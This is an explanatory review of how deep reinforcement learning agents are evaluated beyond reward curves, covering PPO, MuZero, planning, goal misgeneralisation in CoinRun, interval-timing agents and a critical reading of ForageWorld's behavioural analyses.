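# Behavioural analysis of deep reinforcement learning agents and the evidence for implicit planning

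## Model-free agents, reward curves and planning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The approach has produced programs that play Go, chess and dozens of video games at a superhuman level, and others that control simulated robots. Researchers mostly judge these agents by how much reward they collect. Because that total doesn't show how an agent behaved, some researchers also study what trained agents do, step by step, and what their networks compute as they act. Much of this work concerns planning, and in particular whether an agent can learn to look ahead without being designed to.

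### Observation, action, reward

At each discrete time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a reward, which is a single number, along with the next observation. Researchers often study planning with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with an 8-by-8 grid, four boxes and four targets. The agent can push boxes but cannot pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. A single attempt at a level is called an episode.

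An agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has observed. In deep reinforcement learning, the network's weights determine the policy, and learning means changing the weights.

Training aims at a high return, which is the total reward from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return from time t is

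Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Suppose an agent is three steps from an exit. The first two steps each give a reward of −1, and the third gives 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. If the maze also has a nearer exit that gives 5 on the first step and ends the episode, the far exit is still better, by 6.2 to 5. But if γ is 0.5 in the same maze, the return from the far exit falls to −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1, and the near exit is better.

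Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, call the discount factor arbitrary and work out conditions under which discounting makes an agent fail to reach its goal. They would rather minimise a true cost, such as time or energy. Their objection also affects how behaviour is interpreted. An agent that heads for the near exit may be doing what its discount factor favours, so short-sighted behaviour is weak evidence that an agent cannot look ahead.

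The value function gives the expected return from a situation if the agent keeps its current policy. For an agent that always takes the far exit, with γ = 0.9, the value is 6.2 at the start, 8 after one step and 10 just before the last step. Each value equals the next reward plus 0.9 times the value that follows (−1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2). A network can therefore learn values from short stretches of experience, using its own estimate for everything after that.

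A reward curve plots average return, usually undiscounted, against the amount of training. It needs some interpretation even as a measure of success. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compared a new method, PPO, with two older ones on 49 Atari games. When reward was averaged over the whole of training, PPO won 30 games and its closest rival, ACER, won 18. Over the last 100 episodes only, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19. PPO learned faster, but ACER more often finished with a higher reward. Neither count contains information about how the two programs played.

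### Learning without a model: PPO

PPO is a policy-gradient method, so it adjusts the policy directly in the direction that seems to increase the return. It remains a standard reference point. For example, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as background for work on language models.

Training alternates between acting and updating. Several copies of the agent first act for a fixed number of steps under the current policy. For every action they took, the algorithm then estimates an advantage, Â, which is how much better things went than the value function had predicted. If the predicted value was 5 and the return came to 6.2, the advantage is +1.2. The basic update follows the average of

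∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ

over the collected steps. Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and its gradient ∇ is the change in the weights that would make the action more probable. The advantage supplies the sign and the size. Actions that did better than expected become more likely, and actions that did worse become less likely. Then the copies go out and collect fresh experience.

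Reusing one batch of experience for many updates can wreck the policy, because each update pushes further in the same direction. PPO limits the push. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

min( r · Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

with ε commonly at 0.2. Suppose an action had probability 0.30 and a positive advantage. Raising the probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.36, and beyond that point there is nothing more to gain. For an action with a negative advantage, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 0.24. On seven simulated robot tasks Schulman and colleagues scored the variants on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no clipping and no other penalty the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random.

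Nothing in this procedure predicts the next observation. The value function comes closest, but it predicts only one number, which does not specify where a box will be after a push. This is why researchers call PPO model-free. A model-free agent learns from reward alone and has no component built or trained to predict how its environment will change. This definition covers only what the designers put in, and leaves open whether training has produced something inside the network that makes such predictions.

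Georgiev and colleagues call a problem model-free when the algorithm is not given the rules in advance. Under their definition, a program that explores a grid, records every transition and then computes the shortest route is still model-free. By the definition above, it is model-based because it builds a map and uses it. With this map, their program used about 23 times fewer actions on one representative grid than the fastest version of Q-learning, a classic model-free method that learns a value for each action in each state.

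### Planning with a model: MuZero

The best-known contrast to PPO is DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). MuZero starts without the rules of the game and learns a model of it. One part of its network turns past observations into an internal state. A second part takes an internal state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A third part predicts a policy and a value from any internal state. MuZero chains these parts together to simulate a sequence of moves without making any of them.

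Before it acts, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising actions through the learned model until it reaches an action the search has not yet tried. It adds that action to the tree as a new branch and carries the estimated return back to the root. The search runs 50 simulations per decision in Atari games and 800 in board games. MuZero then samples an action, favouring those the search visited most often.

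The model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies, so its internal state can take any form that gets those right and does not have to reproduce what the game looks like. A useful model of an environment may therefore look nothing like it, which matters when researchers search for one inside a network.

MuZero also uses the search to train its network, which learns to match the move probabilities that the search produced so that its first guess at a good move improves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises this as search improving the training targets, which in turn improves later search.

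MuZero therefore plans both to choose actions and to train. Decision-time planning means choosing an action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible future actions. An agent can also plan only during training. In Dyna, an older design, a model generates imaginary experience and an ordinary model-free method learns from it. The resulting policy can then act without looking ahead.

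*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much each use of search contributes to MuZero's performance. It tested variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Atari games, simulated robot control and Go on a small board, and scored them on a scale from 0 (an untrained network) to 100 (full MuZero). A version that looked only one step ahead, and only to compute its training targets, reached a median of 46.7. Deeper search for the targets raised the median to 68.5, while using search only to pick moves during training gave 66.7. Combining the two gave 90.3 without any search after training. Search at test time added the remaining 9.7 points.

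Test-time search helped greatly in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, but only a little in most of the other tasks. When Hamrick and colleagues increased the search to up to 625 simulations per move, the trained agents' median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline, possibly because small errors in the model compound.

It is hard to infer planning from skill alone. MuZero's policy played Sokoban nearly as well with the search switched off, even though the game seems to require thinking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen something similar in Atari games, and suggested that by the end of training the raw policy had internalised the benefits of search. This could mean that the network has stored a very large set of good reactions and no longer looks ahead, or that it carries out some lookahead in its ordinary layers. Switching off the tree search removes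 only the planner that the engineers wrote, so the scores cannot be used to tell these two possibilities apart.

### Memory

In chess, the board shows all or nearly all of what matters, but in most environments the agent sees only part of the state and must remember the rest. Researchers call this partial observability. In Ms. Pacman, for example, Hamrick and colleagues point out that a few frames of video do not reveal when the ghosts will change from edible to dangerous.

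A network without memory cannot distinguish between places that look identical. Suppose two junctions in a maze look the same, but water lies to the left of one and to the right of the other. The network receives the same observation at both, so it produces the same action probabilities, and the agent will either be wrong at one junction or guess at both. To do better, it needs some memory of how it reached the junction.

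A recurrent network supplies that trace. At each step, it combines the new observation, oₜ, with its hidden state from the previous step, a set of numbers written hₜ₋₁. This produces an updated hidden state, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), from which the network computes the action. An ideal hidden state would summarise the past so well that the full history would add nothing to predictions of the future, but real networks fall short of this. Training by reward does not specify what the hidden state should hold. It favours information that helped to earn reward, and the hidden state may also hold other information as a by-product.

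A recurrent agent can also use its hidden state as working space. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues examined is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates them three times before each move. The whole board is always visible in Sokoban, so the agent has little need to remember what it saw, but the repeated updates give it more computation per move. If a model-free agent does plan, these updates are a natural place for it to do so.

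### Looking inside the network

Studies of what a network computes often use two tools, linear probes and interventions. A linear probe is a simple linear model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity, such as the agent's position, from recorded activations (the numbers inside the running network). The probe is kept simple because a powerful one might work out the answer by itself. Bush and colleagues used probes with as few as 160 parameters and compared them with probes that saw only the raw observation. A large gap between the two suggests that the network computed the quantity itself. A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. A hidden state might encode the distance to the nearest wall while every action depends on something else. Researchers test for use with an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activations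 or the weights and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. If overwriting the encoded distance makes the agent turn too early or too late, in line with the false distance, the case for use is much stronger. If every action stays the same, the agent was not using the encoded distance to choose those actions.

### Two questions

Agents with the same average return may have earned it in different ways, which a reward curve does not show. These differences could matter as soon as the environment changes. Whether a model-free agent can plan depends partly on the definition of planning, which researchers dispute. Some older definitions require an explicit world model, which would rule out model-free agents regardless of experimental results. The answer also depends on evidence about what particular agents do and what happens inside their networks before they act.

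## Is the reward curve a sufficient measure of an agent?

### The case for the reward curve

Return is an obvious measure of an agent because the training algorithm is designed to increase it. If a designer wants a program that wins at Pong, and the game gives a point for each rally won, the average score measures what the designer wanted. Many researchers also accept the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call for a more nuanced version of it in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. But for anyone who accepts the hypothesis as it stands, an agent that collects all the available reward has done everything asked of it.

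Return is also easy to collect, because the environment already produces it, and objective, because two laboratories that watch the same episode will record the same number. It also lets researchers compare very different tasks. They usually rescale Atari scores so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1, and can then average over dozens of games, which they can't do with descriptions of strategy. In a simple game, a high score can reveal the strategy too. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) argue in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* for looking beyond reward, but they grant that an agent with a good score at Pong can be assumed to return the ball consistently.

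The published score can differ slightly from what the agent learned to maximise. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that Atari agents usually train on discounted rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so a reward of 1,000 counts the same as a reward of 1. Papers then report the unclipped, undiscounted score. This mismatch is fairly minor, and stating the discount factors used in both training and evaluation partly fixes it. Defenders of reward curves can argue that the better-known faults are also minor and fixable, because they are statistical problems with statistical remedies.

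### Better statistics

Henderson, Islam and colleagues gave the best-known early warning about reward curves in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained one algorithm, TRPO (a forerunner of PPO), ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They changed only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and other chance events. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two reward curves were so far apart that a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016. If the curves had been labelled as two different algorithms, a reader would have concluded that one was better.

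The choice of software also mattered. Three public implementations of TRPO, with the same network and settings, reached average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. Henderson and colleagues recommended more seeds, confidence intervals, significance tests and full reporting of settings. The following year, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) examined how many seeds are needed, and noted that every deep reinforcement learning paper in their review, including their own, had used five or fewer.

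Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much this matters for published comparisons. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. Most earlier results on it came from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small samples from them to see what a study with fewer runs might have reported. The median score across games varied so much that a reliable comparison would take roughly 50 to 100 runs. One method, CURL, had appeared to beat another method, DER, but CURL's published score came from a protocol similar to reporting the best result during training. Under the same protocol, DER scored far higher than that.

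Their remedies start with the average itself. Suppose eight runs score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 1.2 and 50. The mean is 6.65, almost all of it from one run. The median is 0.4 and ignores everything except the two middle scores. The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter and averages the rest, which gives 0.5. To show the uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues resample the runs of each game at random, recompute the average many times and report the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. They also plot a performance profile, which gives the fraction of runs that score above each possible threshold τ:

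F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (M × N)

for M games and N runs of each. When they applied these tools to Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels, they found that several published improvements had only a 50–70% chance of being an improvement on a randomly chosen game.

Later work has adopted much of this and found its limits. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends resampled intervals as the default for most comparisons. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, calculate that rigorous benchmarking will often require more computing time than researchers have, and argue for running another kind of experiment alongside it. Castro, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, compared two Atari agents, DQN and Rainbow, on different subsets of games. Even with the interquartile mean and proper intervals, the ranking changed dramatically with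 the choice of games. He now recommends analysing each game separately and paying less attention to aggregate scores.

These reforms have made it much easier to tell whether one method really earns more reward than another, but they do not show how an agent earns it. Researchers with unlimited runs could know the distribution of returns exactly and still have no idea what their agents were doing.

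### Equal returns from different strategies

A fuller statistic than mean return can sometimes separate two strategies. An agent that earns 10 in every episode has the same mean return as one that earns 0 half the time and 20 the other half, but their performance profiles are very different. Two strategies can also match on every statistic of return. For example, a corridor might have a food patch at each end, ten steps apart. Each patch holds one meal, which regrows ten steps after an agent eats it. Two agents each start a 100-step episode at the east end, where the patch is empty until step 10. The west patch already has a meal.

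The first agent waits at the east patch and eats at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on. The second walks west, eats there at step 10, walks back, eats in the east at step 20, and keeps shuttling. Both eat ten meals at the same steps, so their discounted returns are equal for any value of γ. If the east patch stops regrowing, the waiting agent gets nothing, while the shuttling agent still eats in the west at steps 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, provided that it turns round when it finds the east patch bare.

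Real tasks have this property too. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, say it is well known that one objective can have several optimal policies, which typically visit different states or take different actions. Training can also settle on a strategy that nobody wanted. In Swimmer, where a simulated robot moves through a water-like fluid, Henderson and colleagues found that a policy can reach a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. PPO averaged 107 on this task and TRPO 214. A flailing agent's reward curve rises as it would for an agent learning to swim, and video replays were needed to tell them apart. Henderson and colleagues therefore advised researchers to show the learned policy in action as well as its returns.

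### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also earn full reward in training by pursuing a goal other than the one the reward was meant to encourage. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the left, must get past obstacles and enemies, and receives its only reward for collecting a coin at the far right. In these levels, an agent trying to get the coin and an agent trying to go right behave the same way and earn the same return.

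In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then tested them on levels where it lay somewhere else. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new setting the agent keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal from the one defined by the reward. An agent that dies or gets stuck shows a more ordinary failure, in which its skills have not carried over.

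A moved coin often lies on the agent's route, so the agent can collect it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents touched the real coin more often than that, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a similar comparison. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. Without the random program's result, 59.13% would look like moderate success at finding coins.

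It was also unclear whether the agents were heading right or heading for the wall that usually stood beside the coin. The value function's estimates were highest next to the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. So the value function and the policy of a single agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

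Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level during training was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a high training return is weak evidence that an agent has learned the intended goal. It considers a true goal and a proxy goal that call for the same behaviour in most training levels. Let α be the share of levels where they call for different behaviour, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy gets the best possible return in the ordinary levels and falls short by at most 1 in each of the others, so its average return is within α of the best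 possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the optimum, it can stop at this one whenever α is no larger than ε. With α at 1%, for example, the reward curve could sit within 0.01 of its maximum while the agent pursued the wrong goal throughout.

The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, but not that training will find it. In the experiments, training often did find one. In two of three grid-world tasks, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third task, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

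Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the goals that agents learn by accident follow any pattern. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, some of them with a second object in a later stage of training. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not fixed these choices, but they were surprisingly orderly. A single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often survived the second. Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite bias in a maze agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red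 line 89% of the time. It seems hard to predict which feature an agent will pursue, and the training return contains no information about it.

### Two ways to keep time

Two agents may pursue the same goal in the same task by different means. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) studied this with a task that neuroscientists had used with humans and monkeys. The agent looks at a simulated screen and acts by moving its gaze. A "ready" signal flashes, and a "set" signal follows 10 to 100 frames later (about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds). The agent must then wait for the same amount of time before looking at a target, and it earns a reward if its wait is close enough to the delay between the signals.

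The researchers compared two agents with the same visual system. One had a recurrent network with 128 units, and the other had a feedforward network of the same size, which has no memory. Both agents learned the task, even though it seems to require memory. The recurrent agent learned it almost perfectly. The feedforward agent took longer and was less accurate, but its intervals still matched the samples closely.

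The recurrent agent had developed something like a counter. Activity in its hidden state rose steadily between "ready" and "set", then fell back to its starting level over the same length of time. The agent kept its gaze in a small area near the starting point during the first interval, then shifted it steadily to the target during the second. The feedforward agent moved its gaze along a fixed path as soon as "ready" appeared. At "set" it switched to a second path that led to the target, and the further it had travelled along the first path, the longer the second one took. Because each gaze position gives a different view of the screen, the network could determine how much time had passed from the current observation alone. Deverett and colleagues call this use of the agent's own movements to keep time "autostigmergy", after the biological term for coordination through traces left in the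 environment, and compare it to rats that time an interval with a routine of stereotyped movements.

This is an imperfect example of equal success, because the feedforward agent earned less reward during training and made larger errors. But a lower reward curve could also come from a poor internal counter, or a good one that was not fully trained. The gaze recordings, a purely behavioural measurement, revealed the second mechanism. As with MuZero's Sokoban scores, skill alone is not enough evidence to infer planning. Interval timing remains an active research topic and now has a dedicated benchmark, *Chronocooked* (2026).

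### What better reward tests would catch

Depending on the test, a defender of reward would be partly right to reply that all of these researchers measured too little of it, and that more varied tests and better metrics would reveal the differences in the returns.

Testing an agent on new levels from the same generator shows whether it has memorised its training levels, and CoinRun was designed for this test. The test would not have identified the agents that ran past the coin, because the coin would still have been at the right-hand end of every new level. In the timing task, the feedforward agent did worse on intervals that the agents had not trained on, but this did not show that it was keeping time with its gaze.

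Testing agents on levels that differ from training in a chosen way reveals much more. Moving the coin lowers the return of an agent that only runs right, and removing the east patch immediately distinguishes the two foragers. But someone has to choose what to change. Langosco and colleagues could design their test because they already suspected that the agent might have learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Brown and Young relied less on a specific suspicion and tried every pair from a set of 24 objects, which is feasible when objects differ only in shape and colour.

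A better metric can automate part of the search for levels where an agent fails. Regret is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return there. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze has high regret when the cheese is in an unusual place, so a program that searches for high-regret levels should find those places without any information about the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on levels selected in this way. Their most flexible method, when given the exact best return for each level, prevented goal misgeneralisation in all three tasks at every nonzero α they tried. In practice, the best return is usually unknown. When the same method used estimates from past attempts instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex task, where the agent collects keys to open chests. This kind of search also cannot find situations that its level generator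 never produces.

Gross and colleagues trained several networks to imitate the same expert, then used formal verification to work out every state each network could reach and every action it would take there. Some networks behaved identically in every state they could reach but differed in which inputs most affected their output. No measure of return or other behavioural test in that environment could tell them apart. The differences still mattered in altered environments, where combining such networks gave better results than relying on a single one. The study used a fairly crude measure of influence and networks without memory, so it is better evidence that such differences are possible than that they are typical.

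If two policies act differently in some situation, a researcher can always define a score that rewards the action on which they differ, so that the policies earn different returns. Such a score is a behavioural test expressed as a number, and to choose it, the researcher must already have some idea of what the agents might be doing. Return can therefore be a sufficient measure if people design enough of the right tests, but the ordinary reward curve, which records the training reward on the training tasks, is not sufficient.

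### Why open-ended environments make this harder

Pong has essentially one winning strategy, but in a large, varied, open-ended environment many different strategies can earn a good return. For example, if a task has ten separate parts and each has two equally good solutions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations with the same return. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan add that agents in such environments often settle for rewards that are good enough, so many suboptimal strategies are also possible.

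Variety in training helps only when it breaks the particular link between the goal and its proxy. The CoinRun agents' original training varied the layouts and obstacles from level to level but always put the coin at the end. Varying the coin's position as well corrected their behaviour. A larger world has more such links, and the situations that would break any one of them may come up rarely. By the argument of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the rarer these situations are, the less an agent loses by pursuing the proxy.

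Testing also takes more and more computing. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on each of some 50 Atari games would take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and they expected demanding environments to make even a handful of runs less feasible. Researchers who can train only a few agents have good reason to get more information out of each one. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, the research paper behind the 2026 article, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) make this case with ForageWorld, a foraging environment where agents with similar final performance behaved very differently.

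## What behavioural analysis showed in ForageWorld

ForageWorld places one agent in an arena of 96 by 96 tiles, where it must eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators to survive for as long as it can. Simmons-Edler and colleagues built it on Craftax, a grid-world benchmark, to try out methods from neuroscience and ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Researchers in those fields can't look up an animal's reward function, so they have had to find other ways to work out what the animal is doing.

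### The arena and the agent

Every episode takes place in a newly generated arena. The agent starts at the centre and sees only the 9 by 11 tiles around it, about 1% of the arena. It also receives its inventory and its current health, food, drink and energy, each with a maximum of 10. Lakes never run dry, but food comes from cows, which appear at fixed places and wander outwards. Once the agent has eaten the cows in a patch, new ones take time to appear, so it has to leave and come back later. The researchers tried limits of 48, 72 and 108 cows per arena and chose 108 because it gave a good balance between leaving patches and revisiting them. The design therefore causes some of the revisiting, but how the agents do it is an open question.

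*Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents* (Berg, 2025), a master's thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, studies a closely related agent in the same environment and gives more of the rules. A cow takes three blows to kill. Zombies attack from an adjacent tile, and skeletons shoot arrows from up to five tiles away. Both wander at random until the agent comes into view, then mostly move towards it. Hunger and thirst reduce the agent's health, and it dies when health reaches zero. It can sleep only when its energy is below half, and it cannot move while asleep. An episode can last 100,000 steps, but even competent agents usually die sooner.

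The standard agent learns with PPO. Its memory is a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with a hidden state of 512 numbers, and the whole network has about 6.5 million weights. Training lasts 3 billion steps, or about 45,800 PPO iterations, each using 64 steps from each of 1,024 copies of the agent.

The standard agent was trained on both reward and an auxiliary objective, which was to estimate its current position relative to its starting point. This objective does not involve predicting what will happen next. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), who introduce a simpler foraging environment in *Forager*, object that the agent's success required both privileged information about its global position and many parallel copies of the environment. The information is privileged, because every episode starts at the centre and displacement from the start therefore gives the agent's global position. But "required"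 is too strong, because removing the objective lowered performance only in large arenas.

### What the reward pays for

At each step the agent receives

R = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

where the sign is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. With all four levels above 5, the reward is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. With one level low it is 0.3, with two low it is 0.1, and with three low it is −0.1.

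Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the agent receives positive reward only when all four levels are above the threshold, but their equation still gives a positive reward when two levels are low. Berg prints the same equation and describes "strong negative feedback" if any level falls below 5, but one low level only cuts the reward from 0.5 to 0.3.

The discrepancy affects how an observer should interpret the agent's choices. If an agent lets its food level drop below 5 and explores for another 50 steps before eating, under the equation it gives up 10 units of reward and still earns 15. If reward were zero in that state, it would give up 25, which would look like a large sacrifice for food it expects to find later. Every sleep also begins with at least one level low, because an agent can only fall asleep with its energy below half, but an agent in otherwise good condition still earns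 0.3 per step. Trained agents slept for about 26% of the time, ate roughly once every 95 steps and drank about once every 29.

### Loops, then direct returns

Path analysis is the simplest of the behavioural tests. The researchers plotted the agent's path, cut it into successive stretches and compared them. They did this in arenas that the agents had not trained on, with the network's weights frozen.

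Early in an episode, the agents walked in loops that began and ended at the starting point. Each loop went in a new direction, and the loops grew until they had covered most of the arena. The agents then moved directly between food patches they had already found. They still explored a little, and they returned to the starting point less often. Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) add in *ForageWorld*, a conference abstract on the same project, that agents travelled directly to patches out of view, including some they had not seen for hundreds of steps.

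The weights were frozen, so the agents could not have learned the layout of a new arena through further PPO updates. Any information they had about it had to be on the screen or in the hidden state. The screen does not show patches that are out of view, so the agents' direct returns to such patches are good evidence of memory.

The loops surprised the researchers. In an April 2026 article on the work, Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that the training objective gave agents no incentive to explore more than survival required. This is nearly true, but the training settings include PPO's usual small bonus for varied actions, which encourages an agent to try different moves without favouring organised loops over aimless wandering.

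It is hard to tell how regularly agents take more direct routes back to patches later in an episode, because the published evidence is mostly a set of plotted paths from a few representative episodes. The paper does not report an obvious measure of directness, the straight-line distance between two patches divided by the length of the path the agent took. An agent that walks 40 tiles to cross a gap of 30 would score 0.75, and the score should rise during an episode if later returns are more direct. Late-episode behaviour also comes only from agents that survived long enough to show it, so it may be more representative of the best episodes than of the typical one.

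### Coverage and modes of movement

Occupancy entropy condenses a path into one number that measures how widely the agent spreads its time. If pᵢ is the share of time that the agent spends on tile i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An agent's entropy is 0 if it never moves and reaches the maximum, log₂ 9,216 ≈ 13.2 bits, if it spends equal time on all 9,216 tiles. The researchers tracked entropy over training along with other measures, such as distance from the starting point and exposure to predators. Entropy can distinguish an agent that stays at home from one that roams, but it does not depend on the order of visits, so an agent that patrols its patches in a fixed circuit can have the same entropy as one that moves between them at random.

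Simmons-Edler and colleagues measured the agent's step size and turning angle over a sliding window of seven steps. A clustering program originally written for animal tracking data then sorted the windows into three states, which corresponded to short-range, mid-range and long-range movement. The program had no information about food or predators.

To find what predicted a switch between states, the researchers then fitted conditional inference trees, which repeatedly split the data on the variable most strongly associated with the outcome. The main predictors were the agent's food level, its error in estimating its own position, the presence of predators and the number of cows nearby. Short-range movement clustered around meals, and mid-range movement often coincided with predators.

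The agents move differently in different circumstances, and the researchers found this without deciding in advance which circumstances to look at. The rules of the game nearly guarantee some of these associations. An agent has to stand next to a cow and hit it three times before it can eat, so it can hardly cover long distances while feeding. The link with predators is more informative because the rules don't force an agent to move differently when a zombie appears, but a simple reaction to seeing the zombie would still produce it.

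### Which patch does the agent return to?

The most detailed test concerns the choice of patch. After an agent has found several patches, it can go back to any of them, and an agent that remembers their histories might prefer some to others. To find out, the researchers used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. For a patch with features x₁, x₂ and so on, it estimates the probability p that the agent chose it:

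log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. A positive coefficient β means that the agent chose a patch more often when it had more of that feature. The model had seven features, all drawn from the agent's history with the patch, plus a term for each agent's general tendency. It covered five agents and 7,978 observations. The researchers placed each choice 50 steps before the agent ate at a patch.

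| Feature of the patch | Coefficient | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since last visit | −0.598 | 0.55 | < 0.001 |
| Cows seen there | 0.531 | 1.70 | < 0.001 |
| Error in estimated position there | 0.095 | 1.10 | < 0.001 |
| Predator encounters | −0.093 | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| Earlier eating | −0.080 | 0.92 | 0.008 |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | 0.94 | 0.032 |
| Drinking | 0.007 | 1.01 | 0.809 |

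An odds ratio is e raised to the power of the coefficient. For cows it is e^0.531 ≈ 1.70, so one extra unit of the cow variable multiplies the odds of a return by 1.7, which raises a 50% chance to 63%. For time since the last visit, the odds ratio is e^−0.598 ≈ 0.55, which lowers a 50% chance to about 35%. The coefficients have similar standard errors, which suggests that the researchers rescaled each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation. One unit of the predator variable or of position error changes a 50% chance by only two or three percentage points.

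The agents were slightly less likely to return to patches where they had stayed longer, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues report a mild preference for such patches in the caption to their main figure. The coefficient in the full output is −0.0635, with a 95% interval from −0.121 to −0.006. The calculation treats all 7,978 observations as independent even though many come from the same agent in the same episode, which usually makes p-values too small. This effect's p-value of 0.032 might not survive a correction, but the two large effects almost certainly would.

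The model's pseudo R-squared, a measure of how much of the agents' behaviour it explains, is about 0.12. This is the Cox–Snell version, which cannot reach 1 for yes-or-no outcomes. Its maximum here is 0.75 if half of the observations were chosen patches and half were not, as the reported fit implies. On (geometric) average, the model gave a probability of 0.53 to what actually happened, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. The agents' choices depended on the patches' histories, or on something related to them, but most of what decided each choice is not in the model.

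It is also doubtful that the two large coefficients show preferences. An agent moves at most one tile per step, so a patch where it will eat in 50 steps is at most 50 tiles away. A recently visited patch is also likely to be close. The model has no term for distance, although the paper lists proximity among the things that guide the agents, and Badman and colleagues mention distance as one of the features they analysed. An agent that roamed around one part of the arena would keep returning to recently visited patches and would produce a negative coefficient for time since the last visit. The researchers checked that the seven features did not overlap too much with one another, but that check cannot detect a missing feature.

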